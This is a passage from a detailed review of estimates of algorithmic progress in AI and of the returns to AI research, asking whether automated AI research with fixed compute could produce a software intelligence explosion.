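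exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Efficiency therefore doubled about every 4.6 months. But k comes from only four models in each generation, and small changes in it greatly affect the estimate. The k from Llama 2 gives a fourfold gain a year, and the k from Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. The full range of estimates runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The central estimate is ninefold for the models with the best algorithms for their time, rather than the most capable models.

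This estimate is not directly comparable with the 8.4-month halving time because it covers more recent models and includes some of the gains from post-training, the further training a model receives after pretraining (learning to predict large amounts of text). Progress may also have sped up. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although this figure includes the effect of growing compute. Their test for accelerations also gave false positives 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data with no acceleration.

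Epoch AI's survey lists several other estimates, from threefold a year to a median of sixteenfold, and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. It also explains why such a high figure is puzzling. At tenfold a year, the algorithms of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

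### Innovations that depend on scale

One possible explanation is that some innovations save a larger share of the computation in larger training runs. Most estimates assume the share is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small models with old and new methods.

The first experiments removed modern features from a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Individually, most of these features improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Because the gains overlapped, the features and the move to the transformer itself together improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

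Gundlach and colleagues found larger gains when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly poor level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

The advantage grows because the transformer makes better use of extra computation. For each type of network, the experiments fit the equation

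L − 1.9 = constant · C^(−α)

where L is the model's error in predicting text, 1.9 is the part of the error that no model could remove, and C is training compute. The exponent α is 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for a transformer of early design. If both networks reach the same error, the LSTM's compute is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.089/0.067, or about 1.33. The ratio between them, which is the transformer's advantage, therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.33. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles it.

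Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these curves to the size of notable training runs in 2023. The total gain since 2012 comes to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, in three parts:

- The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed 352-fold.
- A better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7-fold. Until 2022, the standard advice was to spend most extra computation on making models larger. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then showed that size and data should grow at the same rate, and following the old advice becomes more wasteful as models grow.
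- All the other innovations they counted contributed only 2.6-fold.

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in the revised paper, measured in logarithms so that equal percentage gains count equally. (The first version put the total at 6,930-fold, again with about 2.6-fold independent of scale.) The transformer alone accounts for 72%. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes only about 20% of the total gain to it, but notes that this may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more computing power.

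The total is very uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs, which few people have tried to train at larger scales. But the experiments do show the transformer's advantage growing, and the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across the range tested.

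The 2.6-fold remainder may even be too high. It includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain is 7-fold and 20-fold and grows with scale.

When the benefit of an innovation depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older algorithm used as the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so progress measured from that baseline is zero.

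### If computing power stopped growing

A software intelligence explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of computers, so the relevant rate is how fast algorithms would improve without growth in compute. Forethought calculates this rate from the first version of the figures by Gundlach and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2025, with training compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. For training runs that stayed at 10^18 arithmetic operations, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

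Most of the 155-fold gain at that scale still comes from the switch to transformers, which can happen only once. In even smaller runs, of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms gave a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

Tadepalli uses the 2.6-fold remainder as one of several measures of progress. On its own, it implies that efficiency doubles only about every eight years. That is too pessimistic for a world with fixed compute, because a scale-dependent innovation still helps at whatever scale developers have reached when they adopt it. If someone invented a successor to the transformer after compute had stopped growing, every laboratory could gain from it once, but the gain would not increase afterwards.

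A limit on compute could also make such innovations harder to find. An algorithm that is much better in large training runs may perform about as well as existing methods in small ones, or worse. Forethought adds that researchers need little insight to notice a large advantage. Even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

Past progress might also understate how much algorithms can improve. If different algorithms become useful at different scales, the largest computers of the 2030s could make many undiscovered methods worthwhile, and automated researchers could search for them even after compute had stopped growing. Forethought therefore concludes that scale dependence could count for or against a software intelligence explosion. The argument that more progress is possible relies on undiscovered algorithms, whereas the evidence for slower progress at fixed compute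 comes from algorithms that researchers have measured.

There is also evidence that scale dependence is not the whole explanation. Epoch AI points out that capabilities kept improving during a recent year when training compute grew little. It thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Better training data

Training data affect efficiency because a model learns more from a good textbook than from the same number of words of spam. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models with these combinations, using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

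At the largest scale, the newest data cut the training compute needed 12-fold compared with the data of 2019, and the newest training recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest collection draws on a far larger part of the web, and its makers trained a program to select text that improves a model's performance.

Together, the newest data and recipe improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which is about 15-fold over six years and a doubling every 18 months. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap between features of the transformer.

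Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is lower than the roughly threefold a year in earlier work. Their models were too small to benefit from many innovations that depend on scale, and different data would have scored better on different benchmarks. They also left out synthetic data (text that AI models write for training) and data from human experts.

The split between data and recipes may not apply to large models either. Poor text harms small models more because they have little capacity. Large models can absorb more of it, and strict filtering may leave them with too little training text. Many changes to the recipes were also meant to keep large training runs from failing, a benefit that does not show up as saved compute in a small run.

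Still, the results make it less likely that new algorithms alone produced the measured gains. They also raise doubts about how long those gains can last, because most of the collections were drawn from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting more carefully from it are limited.

### The cost of running a trained model

The estimates so far are for training. The number of automated researchers a company could run depends on inference efficiency, and the best evidence on that comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the amount of text each model read and wrote by the model's price at the time, so a model that produces long answers counts as more expensive.

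On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. Part of the fall may reflect shrinking profit margins. The study therefore repeated the calculation for open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so that competition should keep prices close to costs. Their prices fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which leaves

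4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2-fold a year

for better algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This is equivalent to doubling about every 7 months. Competition mathematics problems give nearly the same figure, 3.3-fold.

The result depends on which models are included. With all open-weight models instead of only those offering the best value, the GPQA figure is 0.85 (interval 0.4 to 1.7), a slight decline in efficiency. Leaving out poor-value models is reasonable because an AI company would not choose them to do research, but some of them may be better at tasks the benchmark does not test.

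The rate also varies with the level of performance. Before adjustment for hardware, the price of scoring in the highest range on GPQA fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. A single rate for inference efficiency therefore doesn't show the large differences between easy and difficult work.

Growth in training compute also accounts for some of the fall in inference costs. Developers can reach a given quality with a smaller model by training it for much longer, which takes more compute in training but less each time the model runs. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. With a fixed stock of computers, they could not keep increasing training compute in this way, so inference costs would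 probably fall more slowly.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. Newer models are often larger and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. With the same computers, a company could therefore run many more copies of a model as good as last year's best, but perhaps fewer copies of this year's best.

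The table converts the main estimates to the same units.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Gain per year (range) | Efficiency doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training, image recognition | To 2022 | 2.5-fold (1.4–8) | 9 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.3) | 8.4 months |
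| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated from small models | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold (1.8–2.6) | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, many benchmarks | To 2025 | 6-fold (1–50) | 4.6 months |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold (1.5–1.65) | 18 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference, open-weight models | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) | 7 months |

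The ranges are not comparable. Patel and Han's narrow range covers only random variation between their training runs, and the range from Gundlach and colleagues covers only a 25% change in the gap between exponents.

Tadepalli averages four rates to get the central estimate in a model of AI research. The 3.2-fold gain in inference gets half the weight, and the other half is split equally among the 8.4-month estimate for language models, the 9-month estimate for image recognition and the 2.6-fold remainder that does not depend on scale. This gives a doubling every 9 months, with a range of about 4 to 20 months. Leaving out the 2.6-fold remainder would shorten the central estimate only to just under 8 months, so including it matters less than the reliability of the inference figure, which comes from less than two years of prices.

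### What efficiency measures leave out

Some of the measured gain is not a real saving in compute. When developers distil a small model from a large one, researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT with about 3% of its training compute, but creating it required BERT. Ho and colleagues exclude models known to be distilled, but developers do not always disclose how they trained a model. Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, so that scores rise faster than usefulness. Epoch AI considers this a reason to be slightly more sceptical about fast progress.

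Other omissions make estimates understate progress. Few companies publish how much computation they spend on post-training, so most estimates include little of its effect. Epoch AI cites work suggesting that a single post-training method can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Another estimate equates the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to about a tenfold increase in training compute on science and mathematics tests. But longer answers require more computation each time the model is used, so this gain raises measured training efficiency by more than it raises the amount of research that a fixed number of computers could do.

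Counting arithmetic operations also misses innovations that make the same operations run faster. FlashAttention, a way of organising a transformer's calculations, shortens training without reducing the number of operations. The count also leaves out changes that make large training runs less likely to fail.

Efficiency is hardest to define for new capabilities, because it compares how much computation an old and a new method need to reach the same performance, and the old method may not be able to reach it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long documents. In principle the original transformer could read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short limit it needed so much memory that the processors would have been almost idle. A technique from 2019 removed much of this memory use and made longer texts practical, but it performed somewhat worse on texts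 of the same length. It would have looked worse on a benchmark of short questions, although later versions recovered most of the lost performance and kept the lower memory use.

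## Estimates of the returns to AI research

For AI, researchers have usually measured research input by counting the people who publish on a subject, or their papers. Most central estimates of r lie between one and two, and most of the ranges extend below one. The estimates are less independent than they look, because nearly all are based on the same few data series on image recognition and language models.

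### The first attempts

In a 2020 master's thesis, Tamay Besiroglu compared research effort in machine learning with progress on standard benchmarks. Besiroglu measured research effort by the number of different authors publishing on each subject. For computer vision, the thesis used 56 measures of progress, such as how accurately programs classified a standard set of images. Clancy reports in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that research effort in computer vision grew about tenfold but progress did not speed up, so improvement per researcher fell. Besiroglu found the same pattern in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.

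As with crops and chips, falling research productivity does not show whether r is above one. Accuracy is also an awkward measure of the technology level. It cannot exceed 100%, and a program that improves from 96% to 98% has halved its errors but raised its accuracy by only about 2%. Later estimates instead use algorithmic efficiency, which can keep growing exponentially for much longer.

Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled all the inputs to AI progress together. According to Forethought, it included hardware research, growing spending on compute, and the period when AI can do only part of the research. Davidson's later work focuses on software after full automation, where the value of r matters most.

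### A range of one to four

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from the r of about 1.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for computer vision.

As a rough check, Eth and Davidson also look at algorithms in general. In a survey of many classes of algorithm, the median class improved by 28% a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of US programming jobs rose about 12-fold, and the number of computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

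Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this figure, and the median is indeed fragile. Close to half of the classes hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years. The median class improved by 28% a year, which is a doubling every 2.8 years, so it is at the slow end of the second group. If slightly more of the classes had stagnated, the median would have been near zero, and so would r.

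They then raise the computer vision figure for two reasons:

- Better training algorithms combine with improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Eth and Davidson think this could raise r by up to a factor of two.
- Efficiency measures miss much of the value of new capabilities, which could plausibly raise r by another factor of two.

Applying both adjustments in full would give 5.6. Their best guess is about 1 to 4, "though with high uncertainty". They note that this would not be unusual for a digital technology, since Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for GPUs.

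All of these estimates describe years in which researchers' computing power kept growing. For a fixed stock of hardware, Eth and Davidson halve the range to about 0.5 to 2, again by judgement. They expect r to be near the bottom of the range if progress requires large experiments, and near the top if work that needs less computing power, such as improving prompts and tools, can produce large gains.

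In their examples, the pace of progress depends heavily on where r lies in the range. Suppose λ is one and software first doubles in a month. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next few take 19, 12 and 8 days. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Progress could therefore be very fast for a year even if it later fizzles out.

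### Five adjustments to one number

Davidson and Houlden's follow-up Forethought paper, on how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be, replaces the broad range with a series of explicit steps, again starting from the 1.4 for computer vision.

| Step | Effect | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency per doubling of authors | – | 1.4 | Data, with one growth rate for each series |
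| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments (1.7) and studies of human productivity (2.5) |
| Gains after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| No growth in compute for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Ratio of two estimates of progress in image recognition |
| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Guess about the distance to the limits of software |

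The first adjustment converts training efficiency into research labour. Davidson and Houlden estimate that if developers use a doubling of training efficiency to build a more capable model, the improvement is worth as much as doubling the number of copies twice. This sets η at 2 in Tadepalli's notation.

The fourth adjustment compares the 9-month doubling time used to calculate the 1.4 with the roughly 16 months that OpenAI's study of image recognition found at a fixed level of performance. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to algorithms that became useful only as hardware grew. But the two studies used different methods and covered different years, and the 9-month estimate is very uncertain, so some or all of the gap may be noise.

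In the last step, they assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches them. They expect software to advance about three of those ten orders of magnitude by 2030, which would reduce r by 30%.

Together, the upward adjustments multiply r by nearly 3 and the downward adjustments multiply it by about 0.3, so the result is close to the starting point. Davidson and Houlden then use a range from a third of this result to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6, and treat equal percentage changes as equally likely. This gives a 58% chance that r exceeds one, which they report as about 60%. That probability depends entirely on the median and width they chose.

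The factor of two for capabilities affects the result most. Without it, every later figure in the table halves and the median falls to 0.6. With the same threefold margins, the chance that r exceeds one falls to about 27%.

Davidson and Houlden make a separate estimate for the efficiency of running models, with no credit for new capabilities. They first reduce the 1.4 to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes running a model only two to four times cheaper. Techniques such as storing a model's numbers less precisely then raise it to between 1 and 2. However, this estimate leaves out the three downward steps in the table. Applying all of them would give 0.3 to 0.6, although the step for experiments may be too large for techniques that need few big experiments. (Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency alone is 1.07.)

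The August paper also simulates full automation. It assumes that 30 AI systems, each working at 30 times human speed, replace every human researcher, and that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. In about 60% of the simulations, AI then makes at least three years of progress, at recent rates, within a year. In about 20%, it makes at least ten years of progress in that time. Because the paper attributes half of past AI progress to software, three years of AI progress here means six years of software progress.

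In the median case, most of this compression comes from the initial eightfold jump and little from feedback. Davidson and Houlden set the combined effect of λ and the share of labour in research at 0.3, so with an r of 1.2 each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. Once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, r falls below one and progress starts to slow.

### Counting papers

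In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025), Ho and Whitfill re-estimated r for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. They measured research input by the number of papers in the OpenAlex catalogue, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. For computer vision and language models, they counted only papers that OpenAlex also files under deep learning. They used the Bayesian method of Erdil and colleagues, with a single average growth rate for the technology in each field.

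The median for computer vision is 1.26, compared with 1.44 in the earlier work. For language models it is 1.89, and the whole 90% interval is above one. The next table compares these results with the two Forethought estimates.

| Estimate | Output series | Input series | Adjustments | r (range) | How much is judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Image recognition, training efficiency | Authors | Up for later training and capabilities | 1–4 | Most of the range |
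| The same, fixed hardware | As above | As above | Halved | 0.5–2 | Most of the range |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, training efficiency | Authors | Two up, three down | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | Every step after the first, and the width |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Training efficiency | Papers | None | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | Choice of series and prior |
| The same, computer vision | Training efficiency | Papers | None | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | Choice of series and prior |
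| The same, reinforcement learning | Number of trials needed | Papers | None | Median between 1.2 and 1.9 (0.38–2.71) | Choice of series and prior |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are statistical intervals that assume the Jones equation holds, while the Forethought ranges are judgments of what is plausible after allowing for fixed hardware and other changes. The 1.2 and the 1.26 are therefore close only by coincidence. Using a simple model, Ho and Whitfill expect that their figures would fall by a factor of three if computing power stopped growing, which would put all of them below one.

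The interval for language models is also less conclusive than it looks, because uncertainty about the rate of progress alone could move r from below one to well above it. Ho and Whitfill estimate that efficiency in language models grows about threefold a year, doubling every 7.6 months. An r of 1.89 then implies that the number of papers doubled about every 14 months. If efficiency had doubled at the same rate, r would be one, and some measurements of training efficiency show slower growth, which would put r below one. With the 4.6-month doubling time from recent benchmarks, r would be about 3.

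A single growth rate also hides any change of pace. Ho and Whitfill assume a constant rate of progress but call the evidence for this weak, because reasoning models may have marked an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures from 2024, mostly in mathematics and programming. If efficiency sped up too, an average over earlier years understates recent progress. But r would be higher only if research input had not sped up as well.

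### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use these results to work out how fast progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If AI does all the research and research labour grows in proportion to software quality A, then

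growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β) = constant × A^0.39

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and so takes about 76% as long as the one before. For growth to become ten times as fast, A must double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and assume that the first takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of gains in training efficiency. The total is

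4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, and software would be about 500 times as good as at the start.

The calculation assumes that neither computing power nor data holds research back. It also assumes that a given percentage gain in training efficiency is worth the same percentage increase in the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. This sets η at 1, whereas Davidson and Houlden set it at 2. The example cautiously assumes that the first doubling happens at human researchers' current pace, although Chan and colleagues estimate elsewhere that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers.

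The result depends heavily on λ, which the data barely constrain. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above one unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right, but the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, β is 0.43 and each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. Progress would then become ten times faster after 20 doublings, which would take about 37 months and improve software about a million-fold.

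The example also keeps r at 1.4. If r instead fell steadily to zero over ten orders of magnitude, as in Davidson and Houlden's last adjustment, it would reach one after about nine doublings. Progress would peak at four to five times its initial pace and never become ten times faster. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below one, but say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

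### Biases in the estimates

Counts of papers and authors are proxies for research effort and may miss part of it. This does not bias the estimate of r if the missing part grows at the same rate as the rest, because r depends only on growth rates. The estimate is too low if the missing part grows more slowly, because measured input then grows faster than actual input, and too high if the missing part grows faster.

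**Ideas from outside the field.** Language models commonly use residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network. This idea drew heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Suppose half of the useful research initially came from outside the counted field, and outside research doubled every three years while counted research doubled every 15 months. Over five years, the counted papers would grow 16-fold, but total research would grow less than tenfold. Correcting for this would raise an r of 1.89 to about 2.3.

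Ho and Whitfill think errors of this kind probably make r too low in estimates based on AI companies, because academic research has grown more slowly than company research. But they add that ideas from outside the companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they work at the largest scales. Estimates based on paper counts could also be too high, if the number of researchers they miss grew faster than the number of papers. Companies that train the leading models have nearly doubled their staff each year, and much of their work never appears in a paper.

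Counting only deep-learning papers probably makes r too low. The count starts from a small base, and part of its growth came from researchers changing methods, since many who later published on deep learning had already been working on image recognition or language in other ways. But a count can also be too broad, as Chan and colleagues note, and include many people whose work does not affect the technology being measured.

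**Gains after pretraining.** Most of the output series leave out progress made after pretraining. This makes r too low if including that progress would raise the growth rate of output. Nobody has a long series for these gains, which is why Eth and Davidson allow for a correction of up to a factor of two and Davidson and Houlden settle on 1.45. Correcting only the output may make r too high, because if the input count leaves out papers on fine-tuning and prompting, their authors need to be added as well.

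**Growth in computing power.** More computing power let researchers run more and larger experiments and benefit from algorithms that depend on scale. Measuring research input by counting only people or papers means attributing all of these gains to the researchers, so the estimate of r is too high for a world in which computing power stays fixed. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, which may mean that better hardware made the software gains possible.

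Growth in computing power is the only one of the four whose direction is hardly in doubt, and it could also be the largest. Davidson and Houlden's two steps for fixed hardware together reduce r by 58%, Eth and Davidson reduce it by half, and Ho and Whitfill's simple model reduces it by two thirds. Halving the language model estimate of 1.89 would bring it to just under one.

The returns are also hard to estimate because making researchers smarter is not the same as adding more of them. Chan and colleagues argue that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case more capable models would add more to research than a headcount suggests. Ho and Whitfill agree that this could raise r, but note that r would be lower if output were measured by intelligence itself, which has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

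### False precision

Critics of these models object that equations make guesses look like measurements. Two of the five steps behind the median of 1.2 are plain judgement, and the other three depend on rough conversions. An equally reasonable person could have arrived at 0.6 or 2.4, which are on opposite sides of the threshold of one.

Davidson and Houlden largely concede this. They apply the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to their own work, call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. They also publish a tool that lets anyone change the inputs, and they rely only on broad conclusions, such as that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times faster but would not be thirty times faster without a major change of approach. This defence is reasonable up to a point. Writing the steps down shows that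 the treatment of capabilities determines the answer, which would be hard to see in a verbal argument. But the range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects uncertainty, and the 60% derived from it is no more reliable than the guesses used as inputs.

Ho and Whitfill's deeper objection is that the Jones equation itself may not apply. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply research input by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes, but some discoveries must come one after another and experiments take time to run.

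Eth and Davidson had anticipated part of this. They defend the equation by citing experience curves, which show that the cost of many products falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For transistors and solar panels, this has held over several orders of magnitude. They accept that the evidence is indirect, since it concerns production more than research, and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis. They still think the equation is much more plausible than the main alternatives.

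Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical work on the existing data would add little and experiments would add more. For example, a company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. This would avoid the problem that the number of researchers and computing power grew together. But testing whether a discovery works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which very few organisations can afford. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because outsiders cannot estimate r properly without those figures.

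## Whether researchers or computing power produced the gains

Between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI more than doubled its staff each year, and its spending on compute grew even faster. Better algorithms could have come from the extra researchers, from the extra experiments that the compute made possible, or from both. Estimates of r based on papers and authors attribute all the gains to researchers. This matters little while both inputs grow together, but it would matter in a software intelligence explosion, where research labour would grow and the stock of chips would not.

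### Dividing the credit

The simplest way to include both inputs is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists commonly use for output that needs both labour and capital:

E = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

E is research input, K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the percentage rise in research input when compute rises by 1%. Doubling both K and L doubles E. More of one can make up for less of the other. If γ is two thirds, for example, a laboratory that loses half its compute needs four times as much labour to keep its research input unchanged.

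Nobody can observe γ directly, but a company's spending is evidence of its value. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, γ equals compute's share of its research spending. At that mix, the last dollar spent on each input must add the same amount of research, or the company would gain by moving money between them. If it spends twice as much on compute as on staff, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff, so it must add twice as much research. If a company misjudges the mix, its spending shows only what it believes γ to be.

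Ho and Whitfill used this method for a second estimate of r, alongside the one based on papers. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute's share 59%. A more careful count, which includes pay in shares and leaves out staff who do no research, gives about 75%. They settled on 0.67. The growth rates are in log points, so that 1.1 means a threefold rise each year:

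- compute grew by 1.3 a year (3.7-fold)
- staff grew by 0.85 a year (2.3-fold)
- algorithmic efficiency in language models grew by 1.1 a year (threefold)

Research input therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year, and

r = λ/β = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is the return when compute and staff both grow. If compute is fixed and AI does the research, a doubling of A doubles L but raises E by only a third of a doubling. Acceleration then requires (1 − γ) · r > 1, and the left-hand side is about 0.32. The table shows how this figure depends on how much of the gains is attributed to researchers and how much to compute.

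| What counts as research input | r when all counted inputs grow | The same with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers alone | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Both, compute's share 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Both, compute's share 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Both, compute's share 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Compute alone | 0.85 | 0 |

The middle column hardly changes, because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. The last column ranges from well above the threshold to zero. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Whitfill co-wrote, uses the assumption in the bottom row, treating experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress.

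The same cut lowers Ho and Whitfill's publication-based estimates from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Even these may be too high, because they depend on the number of papers tracking research input as a whole. If papers track only the researchers, and compute grew faster than papers did, r was already too high before the cut.

A different rate of algorithmic progress could change the result. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI survey, r is about 2 and the figure for fixed compute is about 0.67. Efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold a year for that figure to reach one.

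The compute share may also be too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Counting all of the rest as experiments would put compute's share above 80% and the figure for fixed compute below 0.2.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar calculation with rounder numbers. In their figures, efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple each year, so r is one. They leave out the compute that companies use to run AI systems as researchers, because no company publishes it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input may therefore now be growing much faster than in these figures, and dividing recent progress by the growth of staff and experiments alone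 will give an r that is too high.

### What happens if compute is a bottleneck

Under the Cobb-Douglas form, enough labour can always make up for missing compute. A more general equation drops that assumption:

E = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. When labour becomes 1% dearer relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. At σ = 1 the equation reduces to the Cobb-Douglas form. Above one, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can do without more of either. Below one they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on research input however many researchers there are. (The tasks within research that AI can and cannot do raise a separate question of substitution.)

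Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, calculates how high the ceiling would be if an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers arrived today. Davidson gives compute and labour equal weight. The last column of the next table repeats the calculation with a two-thirds weight on compute, as OpenAI's spending suggests. Both columns assume that λ is one.

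| σ | Fastest possible progress, compute's weight 1/2 | The same, compute's weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's pace | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.87 | 100 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 1,000 times | 58 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

A ceiling on research input also changes the condition for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out three cases for a company whose AI can do everything a human researcher does, with compute fixed:

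- if σ is above one, growth explodes when φ + λ > 1, the condition for full automation in the simplest model
- if σ equals one, it explodes when φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1
- if σ is below one, it explodes only when φ > 1

In the last case, E approaches its ceiling and stops growing. Fixed compute then has the same effect as a fixed human research staff in the original Jones model, where growth accelerates only if φ exceeds one. If φ were above one, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI or new hires, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Ho and Whitfill's average β of about one corresponds to a φ of about zero.

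Even with a ceiling, progress can speed up a great deal. With equal weights and a σ of 0.83, 1,000 times as much labour makes research 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times under the Cobb-Douglas form. With 100,000 times as much labour, research is 20 times as fast, compared with 316 times under Cobb-Douglas.

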